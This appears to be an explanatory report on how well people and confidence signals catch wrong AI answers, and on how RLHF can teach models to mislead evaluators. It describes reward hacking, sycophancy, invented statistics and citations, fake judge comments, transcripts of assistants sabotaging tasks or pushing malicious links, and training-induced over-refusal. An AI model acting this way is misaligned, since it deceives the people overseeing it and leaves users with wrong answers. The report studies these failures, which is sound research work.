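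Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts if AI becomes accurate often enough. Each check would also be less likely to find an error. The freelancers had 12 wrong answers among their 48, or about one for every 80 minutes of research. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, they would have had two or three, or about one for every six or seven hours, and would still have needed to recognise each one.

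## Whether confidence separates right AI answers from wrong ones

When most of an AI's answers are right, evaluators could work more efficiently by researching only the doubtful ones, if they could tell which those were. The AI's confidence or the evaluator's own might help identify them if it had good resolution, meaning that it was lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

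A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it assigned to the option it chose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers and explanations.

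Readers overestimated how often the answers were correct. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The researchers call the difference between readers' confidence and the models' confidence the *calibration gap*, and the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones the *discrimination gap*.

Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations were reworded to match the model's internal confidence, so that they expressed doubt when that confidence was low.

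An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a model has 90% internal confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the other half, and both figures are accurate, so 70% of the answers are right. A reader who sees equally assured explanations and gives every answer an 80% chance of being right will have a Brier score of 0.22. If longer explanations raise the reader's estimate to 85%, the score worsens to 0.23. Now suppose the wording shows which answers are doubtful, and the reader gives the confident ones 95% and the others 65%. The reader is still overconfident about both groups, but the score improves to 0.18 because the reader has gained resolution, even without learning anything about the subject.

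Rewording an AI's answer to show the model's confidence helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model's internal confidence is lower when it is wrong.

### Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's

Confidence can also determine whose answer to use, an approach called *routing*. Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering general and expert knowledge, facts, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively. Over 420 people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers left out one set of 300 questions because the AI got nearly all of them right.

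1. The AI answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its most common answer became its final answer, and its confidence was the average over the responses that gave that answer.
2. At least three people answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers combined their responses in the same way.
3. On 634 of the questions, the researchers compared confidence with the answer key and rescaled it. If answers with 85% confidence were right 65% of the time, for example, 85% became 65%.
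4. On the same 634 questions, they searched for the cutoffs that gave the highest accuracy. One rule used the AI's answer unless its rescaled confidence fell below a cutoff. Another switched to the human answer only if the AI's confidence was low and the people's was high.
5. They applied these rules to the remaining 952 questions.

Rescaling confidence to match accuracy can change whether a rule selects the AI's answer or the human's. If the AI is right 65% of the time when it states 85% confidence, and people are right 72% of the time when they state 70%, the human answer is the better choice despite its lower stated confidence.

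The table shows Brier scores on the 952 test questions. The last column gives the score for stating the average accuracy every time.

| Source | Correct | Brier score, as stated | Brier score, rescaled | Constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.214 |
| People, majority vote | 49.9% | 0.253 | 0.222 | 0.250 |

Before rescaling, neither source's stated confidence was much better than giving every answer the same confidence. After rescaling, both were clearly better, so both partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

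Even so, choosing between the AI's answer and a person's hardly improved accuracy. The best rules were right 69.3% of the time, getting four more questions right out of 952 than the AI did alone. Three of those four came from a set of factual questions that people could look up. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule would have been right about 78% of the time. The actual rules used the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions and achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

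### Whether people do better where the AI is unsure

If a rule hands a share s of the questions to people, who are right on a share h of those questions while the AI is right on a share a, overall accuracy changes by

s × (h − a)

It is therefore worth handing a question to people when the AI has low confidence only if people do better on that kind of question. In Xu and colleagues' study, people mostly did not do better. On the 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was lowest for the question type, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the majority vote of unaided people was right 35.2% of the time. The AI's low confidence identified questions that were hard for both the AI and people.

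Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study had a better outcome because the majority vote of non-experts was more accurate than the AI on the one sentence in seven where the AI was least confident. The difference on those sentences was about 10.5 percentage points, which amounts to a gain of about 1.5 points across all sentences. That is nearly all of the improvement from 87.7% to 89.3% that Xu and colleagues cite from the study.

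They used those results to plan their own study and calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a gain of that size, but the gain they found was much smaller. They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The result is compatible with a small benefit from routing or none.

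The participants were also laypeople, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the expert-level questions. Participants could search the internet and consult other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively, so some of the human answers may have had AI help. GPT-5-mini is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mistakes for laypeople to correct, though its confidence might also better indicate which of its answers were wrong.

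Rescaling and choosing cutoffs both require an answer key, which Xu and colleagues had for all their questions. Anyone routing questions that nobody can answer has to use figures from questions with known answers. If the new questions are harder, those figures will probably be too high, just as people tend to be overconfident on questions that are harder than they look.

### When confidence carries no information

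The AI's confidence was least useful on the questions closest to AI oversight. The AI and the human participants had to judge from transcripts, 306 in all, whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some of the assistants were secretly sabotaging a task, and others were trying to persuade someone of a falsehood or get them to click a harmful link.

The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure of confidence would score 50%, and a perfect one would score 100%. They tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence, and all scored about 50%.

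One measure of confidence was how often the AI's 20 responses agreed with each other. It differed from actual accuracy by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Rescaling reduced the error to 5.2 points, but the measure's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones stayed at 51%. An overseer who sent the low-confidence transcripts to people to recheck would in effect be choosing them at random. The AI was right on 76.8% of the transcripts, and the rescaled figures had a Brier score of 0.181, slightly worse than the 0.178 from giving every transcript 77% confidence.

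People and the AI made different mistakes on these transcripts. In one set, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. Threat type might therefore be a better basis for routing cases than confidence, but Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and it rests on few cases.

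### Helping people with the doubtful questions

Routing would also work better if people answered the questions they received more accurately. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. In the first, new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the AI split the question into smaller ones, people answered those with low AI confidence, and the AI assembled a final answer. The table shows how often individual participants answered the 122 test questions correctly.

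| AI's own answer | Questions | People alone | With the AI's top two answers | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so their choices depended only weakly on whether it was correct.

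Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which is plausible, but the evidence is less clear than the two gains make it seem. Given the published margins of error, the 12-point difference between the gains could be due to chance. And on some questions both suggestions were wrong, so even a discerning reader had no correct one to choose.

Splitting a question into parts helped when a person could look up each part. On 20 questions that required chaining several facts, it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 55%. On the 17 transcripts of possible deception, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI that divided up the task produced ten questions on topics such as removing weeds and deterring cats, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

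The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study were most accurate where the AI was wrong when they saw search results and quotations without its verdict. Xu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw complete answers, which they could adopt without checking. The answers helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that would have led them to the right answer. They also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

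### Feeling able to verify an answer

Evaluators can report whether they could show that an answer is correct, which is more specific than reporting their confidence in it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave the same four mathematical problems to three groups of students and staff at a German university campus over six months. Participants could consult ChatGPT. The table shows the results for the last group, which had 23 people.

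| Problem | Think the solution is correct | Say they can prove it | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 100.0% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Right-angled triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Probability of two draws | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Maximum profit | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

On the first three problems, the share of people who said they could prove their solution was close to the share who were right. On the last problem, 80.0% said they could prove it, but 47.8% were right.

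That problem asked how many units of two products a company should make to earn the most. The correct plan was 100 units of product A and none of B, for a profit of 5,000, but many people chose 80 of A and 20 of B, for a profit of 4,600. These figures imply a profit of 50 per unit of A and 30 per unit of B. With a limit of 100 units, anyone who compared the two plans could have found the mistake in a minute. Evidently, people can feel able to check an answer without actually checking it.

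The numbers are too small and uncertain to show how common such mistakes are. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, an earlier report on the same 23 people, that the 80.0% covers only those who consulted ChatGPT, while the 47.8% covers everyone who attempted the problem. But only one person consulted ChatGPT about the percentage problem, and one person cannot produce a figure of 90.9%, so it is unclear whose answers the percentages include. A table in both papers also gives the share correct on the profit problem as 13.0%, which makes people look far more overconfident, but the count of 11 right answers out of 23 supports 47.8%.

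The share of people who thought their solution to the profit problem was correct rose from 63.6% in the first group to 93.8% in the last. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, while the share who asked ChatGPT rose from 41% to 64%. Hümmer and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the rise in confidence to AI, because the groups contained different people and there was no comparison group without AI.

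People become less confident when they notice a flaw in an AI answer. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated 82% of the outputs as perfect. When they noticed minor flaws, their confidence in their own evaluation was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale. Nobody checked the ratings against an answer key, so some outputs that students confidently rated as perfect may have contained flaws they missed.

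### What taking advice does to confidence

AI advice might also weaken any link between people's confidence and their performance. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning. They could then view advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events. GPT-4 also scored the finished plans by how many steps of a model plan they included.

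Plans made with AI advice contained 55% of the steps, compared with 27% for plans made without it. Among people who took advice, those more confident in themselves wrote less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more confident people seemed to write more complete plans, but this trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The difference between these trends was barely significant. The researchers suggest that AI advice makes people worse at judging their own performance.

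The scoring may explain part of this result. Confident people copied less of the advice, which was very detailed, so they may have lost points for relying on their own ideas. People also chose whether to take the advice, so those who took it may have differed from those who did not.

A second study didn't let people choose whether to get advice. It randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of the events or to plan without it. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice did not significantly change this relationship. The first study's result is therefore weak evidence that taking AI advice makes people's confidence less informative.

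The second study provides better evidence of a different problem, which is that incomplete advice may lead people to overlook steps they would otherwise have thought of. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event. People who received the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, while people who planned without it included 25%. Because the advice was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference. Yet people who had used the incomplete advice were more confident in the AI's information than those who had not seen it.

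## AI answers trained to win evaluators' approval

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answer, even when the extra length doesn't make the answer more accurate. If developers train an AI on people's approval, misleading features such as unnecessary length can become more common, and evaluators who rely on them will make more mistakes.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers or choose the better of two. Having people rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on a sample of these ratings to predict which answers people would approve. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

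A language model can earn a higher score by being right more often or by seeming right more often. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a feature more common. They were interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their result applies to any feature. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training pursues reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a share p of a model's answers contain an impressive statistic, and these answers all score d higher than comparable answers without one. After training, the share with a statistic will be

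p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and d is 1, the share rises to 45% when β is 2 and to 86% when β is 4. Suppose instead that half of the answers are correct before training, but evaluators can barely tell which ones, so correct answers score only 0.1 higher. Training with β at 4 then raises accuracy from 50% to just 60%. Small errors in what people reward can therefore have large effects if training optimises strongly enough for the reward.

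### Timed readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with human evaluators. They trained two small language models to earn higher rewards and had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a two-choice question about a long story. They could see the story, the question and the model's argument for its answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. All of the participants rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

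Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers as evaluators, then dropped 10 from each group after a trial round, including people who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or worked carelessly.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments in Khan and colleagues' story debates, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63). Actual correctness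 correlated less closely with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

The table shows the results before and after training. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | False positive rate | Share of judgements that were mistaken | Rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of story arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
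| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

After training, evaluators accepted more outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, we can estimate the rise in accepted wrong outputs as half the sum of the rises in acceptance and in evaluators' mistakes. Accepting one more wrong output adds an acceptance and a mistake, while accepting one more correct output adds an acceptance and removes a mistake, so the sum counts each additional wrong output twice and the correct ones cancel out.

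For programs, that is about 14.4 points, so wrong programs account for the whole increase in acceptance. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the story-argument reward, acceptances of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and acceptances of right answers fell by 4.8. In that case evaluators did worse than a coin toss, though partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

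Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with one reward model, 76% with the other, and 90% of programmers, so a few gullible people do not explain the mistakes either. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a barely significant rise in errors (p = 0.049).

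Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness, using the answer key for the stories and the full set of tests for the programs. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Signs of correctness that stopped working

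Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first simple test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators easily found its error.

Training rewarded the model for passing easy tests. The evaluators' own tests were not used in training, but they tended to be easy too. Such training can make evaluators overconfident. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and correct programs always pass the evaluator's tests. If 20% of incorrect programs also pass, a program that passes has an 83% chance of being correct. If training raises that 20% to 60%, the chance falls to 63%, but an evaluator used to programs from before the training will still be 83% confident.

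Wrong programs also became harder to read after training. They had fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job, and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators could often find an error in the untrained model's clearly organised programs by following the logic. When they couldn't follow the trained model's programs, they relied more on their tests, which had also become less reliable.

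As another shortcut, programmers looked for common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these slips, so its wrong programs passed this check more often.

In the reading task, training made internal consistency a weaker sign that an answer was correct. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made subtler reasoning errors.

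Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In an answer about free access to research papers, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also supported wrong answers with real passages taken out of context, so an evaluator could find the passages in the story and still be misled.

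These descriptions come mostly from individual cases and evaluators' comments. Wen and colleagues counted helper functions and measured the code's complexity, but did not report how much each sign's failure contributed to the rise in false positives.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

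### Payments that favoured certainty

After the AI was trained to win approval, readers more often accepted its wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers more often accepted its wrong programs with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payments did not encourage people to state their true confidence, so these figures are not reliable evidence about calibration.

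Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with 100% confidence and $4 for one with 75% confidence. An incorrect verdict earned $1 with 100% confidence and $2 with 75%. Saying 50% earned $2. If a programmer believes a verdict has probability p of being right, the expected payment is 1 + 8p dollars for claiming 100% confidence and 2 + 2p dollars for claiming 75%.

| True belief in the verdict | Expected pay for claiming 100% | Expected pay for claiming 75% | Pay for claiming 50% |
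|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty pays the most on average whenever a programmer is more than about 17% sure of their verdict. Programmers are always at least 50% sure of the verdict they think more likely, so one who wanted to earn as much as possible would always claim certainty, even when guessing.

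The programmers often said 75%, so they did not all follow this strategy. They may have disliked claiming certainty about a program they had not fully checked, or may not have worked out the odds. Their stated confidence therefore mixes belief, caution and the effect of the payments, which cannot be separated. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise, so they had no financial reason to distinguish 75% from 100%.

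Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme was not a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. They wanted to discourage people from saying 50%, and a payment based on the Brier score would have conflicted with that aim. If programmers received $9 minus $8 times the squared error, they would earn most on average by stating their true confidence, but they could also collect $7 per program by saying 50% without reading anything.

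The payments do not explain the rise in false positives, because they were the same before and after training. But they may have raised the false positive rate in both conditions. They gave people who were unsure a reason to give a definite verdict, and the researchers would have counted "unsure" as a rejection.

### Whether the training was realistic

Wen and colleagues make a claim about RLHF in general in their paper's title, and they describe their training as standard practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed. They found two serious problems in the reading task.

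- The reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.
- The language model saw only the beginning of each story during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

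A model in this position can learn to argue persuasively for a guess but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the reading-task training that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because the older model could not take in enough text. They also had the language model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and the reward hacking disappeared.

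Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in this setting, but another of their runs is evidence against this. When they withheld the story text again but kept the newer model and the changed instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The newer model or the changed instructions must therefore have been enough to remove it. Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible.

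Chandna and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only when reward rises while accuracy falls. This excludes cases where a model becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so they do not know whether outputs from their repaired training would mislead people. They also repaired only one of the three settings, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

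Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate flawed human supervision. People with little time cannot check every argument against a long text, and the judges in some earlier debate experiments had not seen the full story either. The researchers still regard the result as unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. On the shortened stories, they said that common training software cuts long texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have the same problem.

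The reply only partly answers the criticism. A hurried evaluator cannot read a whole story but can search it for a quotation, which a reward model without the story cannot do. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates also had an opposing debater and software that checked quotations. Evaluators' limited time does not justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The paper's appendix shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the story, but readers would not learn from the paper that the language model was missing most of the text.

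Neither side disputes that evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs after the model was trained. They made these mistakes even though they could read the story or run the program, and they tried at least as hard as before. Developers who inspect a few outputs themselves could be misled in the same way.

The dispute is over whether ordinary training would produce such outputs. It may be much less likely to do so in the reading task. A model that has read the story can often find real evidence for the right answer, so the quality of its arguments can help show whether its answer is correct, whereas a model that is guessing has to invent support for any answer, right or wrong.

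This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward, though weak, partly measured whether a program worked. How far the result applies elsewhere depends on how often developers reward code for passing tests that are too easy.

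Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say models have already misled people in real products that developers optimised for users' feedback. They think this experiment reveals little about how often that happens when developers train on paid evaluators' ratings.

### Evidence from 2026

Later experiments avoided some of these problems by using tasks that the model could solve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model to convince a weaker Gemini model that its solutions to maths problems were correct. The judge saw the whole problem and could solve about two-thirds of such problems itself. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

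Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The trained model used authoritative language, called problems flawed, and inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

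Reward hacking can therefore occur even when nobody has withheld the information needed to answer. But the judge was an AI, and a person would probably notice a fake verdict in a solution.

Having the judge choose the better of two solutions, as people often do in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking in a preliminary test. The judge's performance held up for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. The model trained this way peaked at 74.7% accuracy and stayed near that level, while a model trained on the answer key peaked at 77.3%. The critic could also mislead the judge, and without a word limit it won almost every time by writing at great length.

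Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for exploiting a judge may spread across questions more easily than mathematical skill does, because the same trick can work on every question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern in 814 training runs. They trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using rewards from various AI judges.

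When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Rewards for an answer's form carried over easily. When a judge favoured long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. If human evaluators have the same effect, their occasional mistakes on particular answers will matter less than their general habits, such as trusting detailed answers.

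Judges' doubts about a whole type of question also spread to the model. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known for other former states. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges shared the doubt.

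Evaluators may also reward citations without checking them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked publicly released models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models trained only to predict text and 56.7% for models trained further to be useful assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the assistants but not, overall, in the other models.

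A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations rated the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. An evaluator who counts sources without looking them up would probably make the same choice. The assistants were ordinary releases, unlike the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so this result is more relevant to the dispute over realism.

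Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where a model had the most to gain from inventing a source, but found no such pattern. The assistants may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Their further training also included methods other than learning from approval. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

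None of these three experiments measured how often the outputs misled people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did use human participants, 25 in each group, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement. People who saw an AI's reasoning or explanation accepted more of its answers as correct. But the experiment compared ways of presenting an answer, not models before and after training on approval. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to repeat Wen and colleagues' human study with a model that could see everything it needed to answer correctly.

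## Research proposals and long proofs, where feedback comes late or never

Developers with an answer key can find out whether training has made an AI's answers more misleading. A research proposal has no answer key until someone does the research, and even then a disappointing result may reflect poor execution rather than a flawed proposal. An error in a long proof can go unnoticed for decades. Experts usually judge such work, but they seldom get the prompt, clear feedback that weather forecasters learn from.

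### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with each other.

An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

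| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion did not change that. Only preferences held with strong confidence after a discussion clearly beat chance. Discussion may have made strong confidence more informative by exposing simple mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 23%, the two expected different results, for example about how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, a disagreement no experiment could settle.

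A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs in which a researcher thought one proposal was clearly better, so they are weak evidence about choices between proposals of similar quality.

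Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 AI models, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score from 40% to 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring about 60% would still have been roughly 40%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

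### Why agreement with experts is not correctness

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher identifies it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, two researchers will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

For this to equal 77%, a must be about 87%. An AI that always chose the better proposal would then match a researcher's preference 87% of the time.

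But researchers' mistakes may not be independent. If they all favour fashionable topics, they could agree 77% of the time and still be right only half the time. An AI that always chose the better proposal would then score 50%. A score near chance can therefore result from poor judgement by either the model or the experts. Training an AI to score higher could also teach it the experts' shared errors, much as Nguyen's partial experts choose advisers who share their own errors.

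The models are partly at fault. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order does not affect which proposal is better. This kind of test can reveal bad judgement without an answer key, but passing it does not prove that a judgement is good.

Researchers can also score predictions against the results of experiments. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts which of two research ideas had performed better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, while an AI system trained on the results of earlier papers was right 64.4%. Scoring predictions this way measures something narrower than *TASTE* does, because an idea can raise a test score without being important.

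Experts may also change their minds once someone has done the work. In another 2025 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out a research idea written by either an expert or an AI. When reviewers judged the finished projects, ratings fell more for the AI's ideas than for the experts' ideas. On several measures, the AI's ideas went from scoring higher to scoring lower.

### Two committees for the same paper

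Reviewers at scientific conferences judge finished papers, which give them more information than proposals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured reviewers' consistency by sending some papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23%) in 2021.

The 2021 committees thus agreed 77% of the time, the same as in *TASTE*, but this was a weaker result. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, so committees choosing at random would have agreed 65% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers, compared with 50% in *TASTE*. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

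Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, though, since they partly reflect fashion and acceptance itself may affect them.

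These experiments measured consistency more directly than confidence. In a survey at the 2021 conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 25% of papers got in. This shows that people can be badly overconfident in a field where they regularly learn whether they succeeded. It does not show how well calibrated reviewers are, because the authors were judging their own work and had to predict a rather erratic process.

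### A proof checked after forty years

Computers can now check mathematical proofs, though often long after experts have made up their minds. One example concerns the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Few people can have read it all, so most mathematicians who used the theorem had to trust others' work.

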